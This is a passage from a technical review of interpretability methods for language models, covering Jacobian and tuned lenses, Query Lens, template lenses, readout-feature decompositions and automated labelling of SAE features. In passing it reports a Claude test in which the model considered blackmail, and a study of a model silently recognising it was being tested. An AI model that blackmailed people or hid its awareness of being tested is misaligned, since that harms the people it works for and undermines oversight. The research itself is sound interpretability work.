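The right-hand side is the slope from ordinary linear regression, the matrix that best predicts the final stream from h. Cov(h) describes how the entries of h vary together, and Cov(final, h) describes how they vary with the entries of the final stream. Regression only measures correlation, so this equality would mean that little about the Jacobian lens is causal. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, because a few values are far larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues treat this as a source of error in their account, and found in Qwen3-8B that it grows towards the early layers. Their proof also treats the final stream as a function of h alone, but in a real model it also depends on the other positions.

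Sparse features are very far from Gaussian. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 in nine texts out of ten and 10 in the tenth, and it raises a logit by the square of its activation. The slope is 0 in the nine texts and 20 in the tenth, so the average slope is 2. A regression line has a slope of 10, which is also the true effect, per unit of activation, of removing the feature where it is active. The average gradient is therefore too small by a factor of five. If this factor differed between tokens, the order of tokens in the feature's list would also change.

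The lenses also differ in that the tuned lens learns to predict the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes all later ones. An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper thought this explained most of the measured gap, because versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. In the reviewer's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model typically retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan". The word is very unlikely to come next but may well come up later, so a lens that includes later positions is more likely to show it at "Jordan".

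Averaging also determines which directions the lens can read at all. Ostrow and colleagues show that the length of a direction v after the lens has transformed it is a product of three factors:

length of J̄_l v = average size of effect × agreement across positions × agreement across texts

Both agreement terms lie between 0 and 1. In the "cat" example, the two effects have lengths of 1.5 and 1, with a mean of 1.25, but the average of the effects themselves has a length of 0.90. With a single position, the agreement across texts is therefore 0.90/1.25 = 0.72. A direction that carries the topic of a document might score high on both terms. The copying features whose scattered effects Hoang and colleagues measured would score low, and no average over texts will produce a useful list of tokens for them.

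Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect in the average. The lens was significantly better at showing the correct intermediate concepts when it used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects, so many of the other positions seem to add mostly noise.

### How accurate are the lists for single features?

The Anthropic comparison used whole activations, whereas Lee and colleagues tested token lists for individual SAE features. They steered one feature at a time on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", at strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. They then found the 25 tokens that steering moved furthest up the model's ranking. A method's output score is the share of these 25 tokens that also appear in its own top 25.

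The last column of the table gives a direct measurement. Lee and colleagues set the feature to a fixed activation on ordinary text and recorded which logits rose most. They tried three activation values, and the table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
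| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

Query Lens does better in every comparison, but the gain is small. On GPT-2 Small, it finds an average of 3.8 of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most, compared with 3.1 for the logit lens. On Gemma-3-1B, it finds 2.3 compared with 2.0, and the confidence intervals overlap. A random list would almost never contain even one of these tokens, so the lists carry information. But someone who picks a single token from a top-25 list and says that the feature promotes it has, at best, about a one in seven chance of picking one of the 25.

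The score counts only exact matches, so the low scores don't mean that six-sevenths of every list is wrong. For example, "dog" gets no credit if steering promotes "dogs". The score also ranks tokens by how many places they rise. A token in second place can rise only one place, but one in 40,000th can rise thousands, so the score mostly concerns tokens that were very unlikely to begin with. The direct measurement doesn't approximate the later layers, yet it scored no better than Query Lens, so much of the mismatch must come from the choice of texts, steering strength and ranking rule. A top-25 list is reasonable evidence for a theme that many of its tokens share, but weak evidence about any one token.

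Averaging over layers also hides how the scores change with depth. Lee and colleagues broke the scores down by layer for a smaller SAE on the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B. They included a first-order version of Query Lens, which keeps only the routes through at most one later block.

| Layer | Logit lens | First-order version | Query Lens | Share of the effect that varies with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
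| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 89% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 71% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 51% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 20% |

In the middle of the model, the gradient nearly doubles the score, from about one token in 25 to about two in 25. By layer 22, the logit lens is best. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that including the later blocks adds the indirect effects but also adds variation between texts, and near the end of the model the indirect effects are too small to make up for that variation.

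The last column measures this noise as the share of the effect's average squared size that comes from differences between contexts. At 89%, the effect in a typical context is about three times as large as the average effect and points mostly in other directions. Even choosing the best of the three methods for each feature, which requires knowing the answer, would raise the score at layer 7 to only 5.9%. The lenses may do poorly on early features less because they are inaccurate than because these features have no fixed list to find.

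The tuned lens predicts outputs well, but in most of these tests it was slightly worse for features than the plain logit lens. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The lens was trained on whole residual stream vectors, each a sum of many active features, but here it was applied to single decoder directions, which differ in length and structure.

The Anthropic team's results suggest another reason. They found that the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, so its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the offset b_l, which is the same for every input. An offset can improve predictions by favouring common tokens, but it gives no information about a particular feature. If the matrix is also close to the identity in the smaller models, that would explain why the two lenses' scores for features are so close.

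Query Lens lists are also easier to read. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate how well each list fitted a single theme, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 4.9 to 6.0 on GPT-2 Small and from 5.1 to 7.0 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Qwen3-1.7B the output score rose by only about one percentage point, so readability can improve much more than accuracy does.

Query Lens can also find what activates a feature. It uses the gradient to carry the encoder direction back through the earlier layers to the input embeddings, then looks for the tokens that would raise the activation most if they replaced the current one. Lee and colleagues compared the top 25 tokens with those on which each feature peaked in real sentences. On GPT-2 Small, the top 25 included 39% of the peak tokens, compared with 8% when they multiplied the encoder direction directly by the embedding matrix. On Gemma-3-1B, the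 figures were 14% and 2%. The gradient therefore helps much more with finding what activates a feature than with finding what the feature promotes.

### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

One independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium failed. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for the predicted token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and better at the other by a single place.

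This part of the result agrees with the Anthropic paper, which also found that the Jacobian lens was worst at predicting the next token. The second test is a stronger challenge because it measured the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead, where a lens that includes later positions should have an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller but widened for tokens further ahead.

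The author fitted the lens on only 30 texts, but that can't fully explain its poor results. Refitting on 150 texts changed almost nothing, and the Anthropic team's lens beat both alternatives with as few as 10. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, which often have unusual activations, helped more. This improved the lens's typical rank in early layers by a factor of 20, but the lens still did worse at every layer.

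Two further checks showed that rank can be a misleading measure. In the last step, both lenses add the same constant to a given token's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of how common the token is. A lens can therefore rank the right token fairly high just by favouring common ones. Subtracting the constant made both lenses do much worse but didn't change which one won. In the second check, the author kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the average Jacobian, and the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But it won by ranking common tokens high regardless of the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas. Most of the remaining numbers in the Jacobian belonged to two entries of the stream that are known to take very large values in GPT-2.

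The future-token result is still unexplained, but the Jacobian lens may have given its top tokens too much probability. The test heavily penalises confident mistakes, so this would produce about the same gap at every distance, as was seen in GPT-2 small. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2 small, which leaves a replacement less to correct. Lee and colleagues found that it was closer to the final output there than in any of the other seven models. Neither test measured how well the lenses detect unspoken intermediate steps, the task on which the Jacobian lens did best. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on GPT-2, and a model that small may compute few such steps.

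Results on larger models are more favourable. The invited reviewer's team fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on only 25 texts and reproduced several of the paper's findings. They also found that on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse with no context, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" shortly before it showed "song" or "poem". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text, although the team describes this result as preliminary.

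The reviewer found the evidence for intermediate steps convincing overall, but noted that if "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, swapping France for China could change the answer without any intermediate step. In that case, swapping the answer itself should work just as well. In Claude, swapping the intermediate worked much better in the layers that mattered, but on some Qwen prompts the two worked about equally well. The reviewer expected the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and recommended it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

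Another replication reproduced five of six main findings in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most clearly in the largest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on Minerva-7B by looking for content that the model suppressed in its answers. The Jacobian lens found it on slightly more prompts at every depth, for example on 23 prompts versus 20 between 35% and 61% of the way through the model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers fitted lenses for 36 models. Its developers noticed that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better there when applied to fewer layers.

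A lens may be a poor detector even if it shows the right concept when a researcher knows where to look. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict when a model had recognised a test without saying so. The lens scored 0.53 with the Anthropic team's choice of words and 0.72 with a longer word list, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the lens scored 0.75 at detecting when the model had silently followed a hint. Counting the words in the transcript scored 0.69, and the lens didn't beat that by the margin the experimenter had set in advance.

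## What can make a list of tokens misleading?

Even a lens that carried every feature to the last layer without error would still have to use the unembedding matrix, which describes a feature with single tokens. Tokens don't match concepts one to one. The token "bug" has two unrelated meanings, the word's plural and capitalised forms have separate tokens, and "blackmail" may have no token of its own. If the lens is fitted, the texts used to fit it can also determine which of two suitable words ranks first.

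### One token, several senses

Suppose the first entry of a two-dimensional stream stands for insects and the second for software faults, and that u_bug = (1, 1), u_insect = (1, 0) and u_error = (0, 1). The states (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give "bug" a score of 3. A reader can tell the two states apart only from the rest of the list, because "insect" also scores 3 for the first state and "error" also scores 3 for the second.

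He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found a way to split the score itself. They train an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, which turns each token's vector into a sum:

u_t = μ + a_t1 q₁ + a_t2 q₂ + … + r_t

Here μ is the average row, and the q's are directions that many tokens share, called readout features. At most 256 of them have a nonzero coefficient for any one token in the main experiments. The residual r_t is whatever the SAE misses. If h is the vector that a lens passes to W_U, readout feature k contributes

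(a_bug,k − a_insect,k) × (q_k · h)

to the difference between the logits of "bug" and "insect". The average row cancels, and the contributions plus the residual term add up exactly to the difference.

On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The readout features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the residual contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features whose top tokens were words like "defect", "crash" and "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", "bug" scored 7.7 above "error". Features for mosquitoes and bees contributed to this difference, and the residual was 1.4.

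To see how often the residual is small enough to ignore, He and colleagues split 8,009 logit differences across six models. They counted a difference as covered if the readout features alone gave the right sign and an error less than half the size of the difference. Coverage was 72–81% depending on the model, 9 to 17 percentage points higher than the best of six simpler decompositions. In a related test on Qwen and Gemma models, shuffling the coefficients between tokens reduced coverage to 8–10%. The typical error was about 0.7 logits regardless of the size of the difference, so coverage was 97% for the largest differences but only 23% for near ties. The method therefore often can't explain why a token narrowly beat the runner-up.

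The short lists of readout features in such an analysis also leave a lot out. On Qwen3.5-2B, it typically took 76 features to account for 80% of the total size of the contributions. The features are not fixed units of the model either, since retraining the SAE often spread the tokens of one readout feature over several new ones.

The word-sense test is better evidence that the parts mean something. It used a public collection of sentences in which ambiguous words are marked with their intended sense. For each sense, the researchers picked the eight readout features whose contributions best distinguished it in the training sentences. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most. This method was right 90% of the time on Qwen3.5-2B, 92% on Qwen3.5-9B and 80% on a distilled Llama model, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels.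 A simple classifier that used the whole vector h did better, at 92% to 97%. The state therefore contains the word's sense, but adding the parts together to get the token's score loses it.

The same split should work for an SAE feature that promotes "bug" if we replace h with the feature's decoder direction, but He and colleagues tested it only on whole activations.

### The fitting texts can choose the word

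The Jacobian lens averages a direction's effect over many texts, and that effect may depend on the language of the text. Suppose that strengthening a direction for London raises the logit of "London" by 1 and the logit of its Chinese name, "伦敦", by 0.2 when the surrounding text is English, and that the two amounts swap when it is Chinese. A lens fitted on English texts will put "London" first and one fitted on Chinese texts will put "伦敦" first, though both averages are correct for their own texts. If the texts are a mixture of the two languages, the name in the majority language will come first.

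He et al. found this case in Qwen3.5-9B. They wrote a prompt in Chinese that gave the capital of China, and asked for the capital of the UK. A lens fitted on English texts gave "London" for the vector at layer 26, and one fitted on Chinese texts gave "伦敦" for the same vector.

They then compared lenses on 80 prompts, fitting each lens on 100 texts. In Ministral-3-8B, they fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts, to see how much the choice of texts matters within a language. The table shows how often two lenses rank different tokens first.

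| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

English and Chinese lenses for Qwen3.5-9B disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and tripling the number of fitting texts hardly changed this. English and German lenses disagreed on 29% to 80%, so lenses can disagree even when their languages share a script. Lenses similar to the tuned lens had the same problem.

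The top tokens differ partly in wording and partly in content. When they differed, the same readout feature still contributed most to both in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the London example, one readout feature dominated both scores. Across all readout features, the contributions to the two top tokens had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with less than 0.10 between different concepts. But two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98 or 0.99, so changing the language does more than translate the top token.

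*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens changes little when the average includes more texts or leaves out certain positions. These checks are useful, but neither varies the language of the texts.

### Does a model "think in English"?

Researchers have often used token lists to argue that multilingual models work partly in English. The Anthropic team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, next to the Chinese answer. When the team swapped the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The team suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English.

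The word list alone can't support that claim, because a lens fitted on Chinese texts might have shown Chinese words. The swap is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses these directions to produce a Chinese answer. But the swap would work just as well if the direction represented bigness in any language and the lens merely displayed it as an English word.

Other ways of reading the same vectors give different answers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. It models the activations for each language as a cluster and finds the cluster a new activation most likely belongs to. The logit lens gave English much more weight than the cluster method did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through models such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens mostly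 favored the language of the task, perhaps because it is trained to predict the final output. All the methods found little English in the later layers of the most multilingual models, so the results also depend on the model. Languages share word fragments, which can make it hard to tell which language a list is in, so *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the fragments into whole words before identifying the language.

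Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on Gemma-3-4B instead of relying on token lists. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In the six pairs of directions where the successful run translated into English, copying at layer 15 raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the copied vector carried the choice of English and nothing about the sentence's content, which began to matter at layer 17.

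The prompts in the successful runs asked for English, so this switch alone doesn't show that English is the default. Other target languages were settled much later, at layer 24, which is better evidence. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. They could reproduce the early switch by adding a single direction to the stream, but not with any set of SAE features they tried. The English default may therefore be real but missing from the feature labels.

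### Concepts longer than a token

A token may be only the beginning of a longer word, which the reader has to recognise. When Claude considered blackmailing someone in one of the Anthropic team's tests, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext". Without context, a feature that promotes "black" could concern a colour, a crime or a black hole.

Adding or averaging the vectors of a word's fragments doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested averaging on words that do have their own token. They split words such as "airport" into "air" and "port", averaged the two fragments' vectors, and looked for the closest match among 500 whole-word vectors. Depending on the model, the match was correct for only 23% to 67% of words.

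The template lens, which the Anthropic team built for longer words, starts from text instead of from the unembedding matrix. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The team averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The vector μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. The inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the next word is. Suppose the passages for a word raise the first entry of the stream by 2 and the second by 1, but the first has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1. If the entries are uncorrelated and λ is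 negligible, the template is (0.02, 1), so the second entry gets almost all the weight.

This lens showed "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens had shown "black". On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it found concepts of one to four tokens about equally often, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts. Using templates to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the model's answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

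The team reports that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. In the last layer, the lens ranked the word the model was about to write among its top ten only 67% of the time, even when that word had a template. A few words ranked near the top on many unrelated texts, so the team removed them from the vocabulary.

The biggest weakness is probably that someone has to choose the words in advance. Gong and colleagues built their own version for five open models, with a list of 38,400 concepts, and tested it on 2,400 prompts that each involved an unspoken concept of several tokens. The list contained 26% of these concepts, and the lens put the right one in its top ten on 22% of prompts on average. Adding the missing concepts to the list raised this to between 68% and 81%.

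Concept Lens, an alternative method, builds its list by taking high-ranking tokens from a Jacobian lens as possible beginnings of a concept's name and having the model complete each one with the original prompt in context. To get a vector for a candidate such as "black hole", the method puts it in a fixed prompt and averages the activations over an unrelated sentence that follows. It then ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the activation being interpreted. The right concept reached the top ten on 37% of prompts, or 55% with a variant of the Jacobian lens that reads early layers better.

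A candidate may come from the prompt rather than the activation. To address this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation, which changed the ranking sharply. In swaps, their vectors replaced the old answer with the new one in the model's top ten in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with 1% to 10% for their template vectors and at most 2% for random directions. They also acknowledge that the model may not represent a concept even when a question seems to require it.

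### Crowded lists and how to check them

Variants of a single word can crowd more informative tokens out of a list. In Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by similarity to the direction that separates "bug" from "insect". Of the 12 closest tokens, ten were forms of "bug", such as "Bug", "bugs" and "buggy", and the other two were "insects" and a Chinese word for insect. Words that indicate the software sense, such as "debug" and "glitch", ranked just below these 12. For the direction that separates "bug" from "error", even the top 30 tokens were all variants or translations of those two words.

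One remedy is to group variants before reading the list. Another is to choose tokens one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the feature's direction before choosing the next. Suppose a feature has the direction (3, 1) and there are three tokens, "bug" at (1, 0), "Bug" at (0.96, −0.28) and "crash" at (0, 1). Their scores are 3, 2.6 and 1, so a top-two list contains "bug" and "Bug". Subtracting 3 times the vector for "bug" leaves (0, 1), on which "Bug" scores −0.28 and "crash" scores 1, so the second choice becomes "crash". The Anthropic team used a more careful version of this procedure and found its lists less redundant. Readout features can also be redundant. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the three largest contributions came from three features for forms of "delete".

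Common tokens need a different correction, because they can score highly for almost every feature. Suppose a feature gives "the" a score of 4 and "bug" a score of 3, but across thousands of other features "the" averages 3.9 and "bug" 0.1. Subtracting these baselines leaves 0.1 and 2.9, so "bug" moves to the top. Unlike centring, this changes the order of the feature's scores. The corrected list shows what is distinctive about the feature, but only the original scores estimate its direct effect on the logits, so it makes sense to keep both.

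Comparing a feature's token list with lists for random directions, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons, shows how much of the apparent theme comes from the method or the reader. This control seems especially important for Jacobian lenses in early layers, because the Anthropic team found that the lens's token vectors lie in a small part of the space in those layers. Unrelated features may well produce similar lists as a result.

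The tokens a feature suppresses can help show what it distinguishes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for this kind of direction. A feature that promotes "London" and suppresses "伦敦" probably has more to do with the choice of language than with the city, while one that promotes both more likely relates to the city. Often, though, the suppressed tokens have no clear theme.

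The remaining check for a fitted lens is to fit it again on different texts, preferably in another language, and keep only the conclusions that hold for both. Fitting a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one GPU. In the London example, the conclusion about the city would have held with a second lens, but there would have been no reason to say the model was thinking in English.

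## How do automated interpreters write and score labels?

A token list describes a feature only in single tokens and does not directly show which texts activate it. A label in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns in algebra", can better describe both the feature and the texts that activate it. A language model usually writes the label from texts on which the feature is active. Language models usually score the labels too, because an SAE can have a million features, far too many for people to label or check.

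Researchers first automated the writing and scoring of labels for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and asked for a short explanation. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work, which has the same title, that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons but that its explanations were worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

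### From activating texts to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open pipeline, built by the research group EleutherAI, that does the same for SAE features.

The pipeline first runs the model on a large sample of text and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens. The choice of text limits which features can get a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features per layer were never active on this sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

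Next, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. Labels based on the excerpts with the strongest activations were concise and specific but often didn't fit texts that activate the feature weakly. Labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be informative.

The pipeline then puts double angle brackets around the activating tokens in each excerpt and lists their activations after the excerpt. In an example from a July 2024 EleutherAI post, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so it is easy to guess that the feature detects idioms.

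Finally, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B in most of the experiments) reads the excerpts and briefly describes what they have in common. One feature's excerpts included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as a human's. Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help much, and in EleutherAI's earlier tests it made the labels vaguer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. They expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

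### Four kinds of score

| Score | What the scoring model reads | What it predicts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | The activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | The label and several texts | Which texts activate the feature | Share of correct answers, or a similar measure |
| Fuzzing | The label and several texts with marked tokens | Which texts have the marks on the activating tokens | Share of correct answers, or a similar measure |
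| Intervention | Text that the model wrote with and without the feature raised | The label | How much likelier the label becomes |

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, which takes a lot of computation because the scoring model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost at least $3,600 by simulation, compared with $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing.

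Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers. The label "the word 'bank'" would score well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token in every activating text. It would score worse on detection if the test included texts about money that contain "bank".

Intervention scoring is the only one of the four that tests what the feature changes:

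score = average log p(label | text written with the feature raised) − average log p(label | text written normally)

Here p is the probability the scoring model gives the label after reading the text. If p is 0.02 for the altered text and 0.005 for the normal text, the score is ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to label, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

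In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One of these features made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description. A low score on the other three tests can therefore mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe the feature's effect on the output.

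Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well the labels for 81 features fitted the activating texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### A detection score on ten texts

EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test for it uses five texts that activate the feature:

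- "Don't stop reading now"
- "We don't stop for lunch"
- "They don't stop at red lights"
- "The rain won't stop"
- "She won't stop calling"

It also uses five random texts that don't: "The recipe needs two eggs", "Shares fell on Monday", "He was born in Leeds", "Click here to register" and "The river floods in spring".

The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a scoring model that applies it correctly gets all ten texts right, because none of the random texts contains the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and misses the two texts with "won't", so it scores eight. The broad label therefore scores higher than the narrow one and the same as the correct one.

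If we replace four of the random texts with "The bus stop was empty", "Stop at the next junction", "We had to stop" and "Can anyone stop the war?", the vague label gives the wrong answer for all four.

| Label | Correct with random negatives | Correct with four harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

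A larger random sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "stop" occurs in one passage in 200 and the feature is active in one passage in 10,000. A test with 50 random negatives has a 78% chance of containing no "stop", so the vague label will usually get a perfect score. But in ordinary text, only one in 50 of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

EleutherAI suggests taking harder negatives from texts that activate features with similar decoder directions, but had not yet got this to work well. A test that uses only random texts has the opposite problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A random sample may contain neither, so the test can't detect that a label leaves one of them out.

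Fuzzing puts wrong marks in texts that activate the feature, which should automatically provide harder negatives. But in EleutherAI's tests, the scoring model missed most of the wrong marks, even though they were on randomly chosen tokens.

### Interpreters that run experiments

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations by writing new texts and measuring the feature's response, so it can check guesses that recorded texts alone can't settle. This extends the counterexample idea in OpenAI's work on neurons. SAGE uses GPT-5 in several roles. One instance reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, the system writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model being studied and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different text. The final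 label combines the accepted explanations, so a feature that responds to two unrelated things can get a label that describes both.

Neuronpedia automatically labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". A feature in Gemma-2-2B had a label about locks and synchronisation in multithreaded programs. SAGE confirmed this label with code in several languages and checked that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

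Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features per layer, from four layers in each of three models. They measured how often new texts written from a label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activations on held-out text. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on the first measure and Neuronpedia 0.30; on the second, SAGE scored 0.71 and Neuronpedia 0.64. The first measure is biased towards SAGE, because SAGE also writes texts to activate the feature when choosing its labels. The gain on held-out text is better evidence that SAGE's labels are more accurate, but it is fairly small, and there was no gain in one layer of Qwen3-4B.

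### Adding the feature's effect on the output

SAGE's experiments still test only what activates a feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons (2023)* tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little causal connection to the concept they named. One remedy is to show the labelling model evidence about the output.

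Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of labeling a feature from its effect on the model's output. In one, they gave GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens the feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, according to the logit lens. In the other, they held the feature at a high activation on 32 random prompts, averaged the change in each token's logit, and gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. They also combined this evidence with texts that activate the feature, either putting all of it in one prompt or joining the separate labels.

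The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers raised the feature at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

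Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from output evidence did better on the output test, often by large margins. Labels that combined all the evidence usually did best on both. In Gemma-2-2B, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on each test. They passed the output test, a three-way choice, for about 66% of residual-stream features but only 45% to 50% of features from MLP blocks.

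The input test is lenient. The label "the word 'stop'" would probably pass it for the feature in the earlier example, because one "don't stop" among the five sentences would raise the average. This may partly explain why labels written without any activating texts scored within 3.5 percentage points of the usual labels for Gemma-2-2B's residual-stream features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels by hand for 100 features whose labels passed both tests. For 41 features, the label from activating texts and the label from promoted tokens were similar. For 23, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept, and for another 23, the two labels described different parts of what the feature does. One feature, for example, is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Either label alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as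 "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

EleutherAI had also seen promoted tokens improve a label. A feature in a Pythia model was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but its top promoted tokens included " her", " she" and " herself". Given these tokens, Llama changed the feature's label to match. But adding promoted tokens to the prompt didn't noticeably raise scores across features. Detection and fuzzing only test when a feature is active, so their scores don't measure how well a label describes the feature's output.

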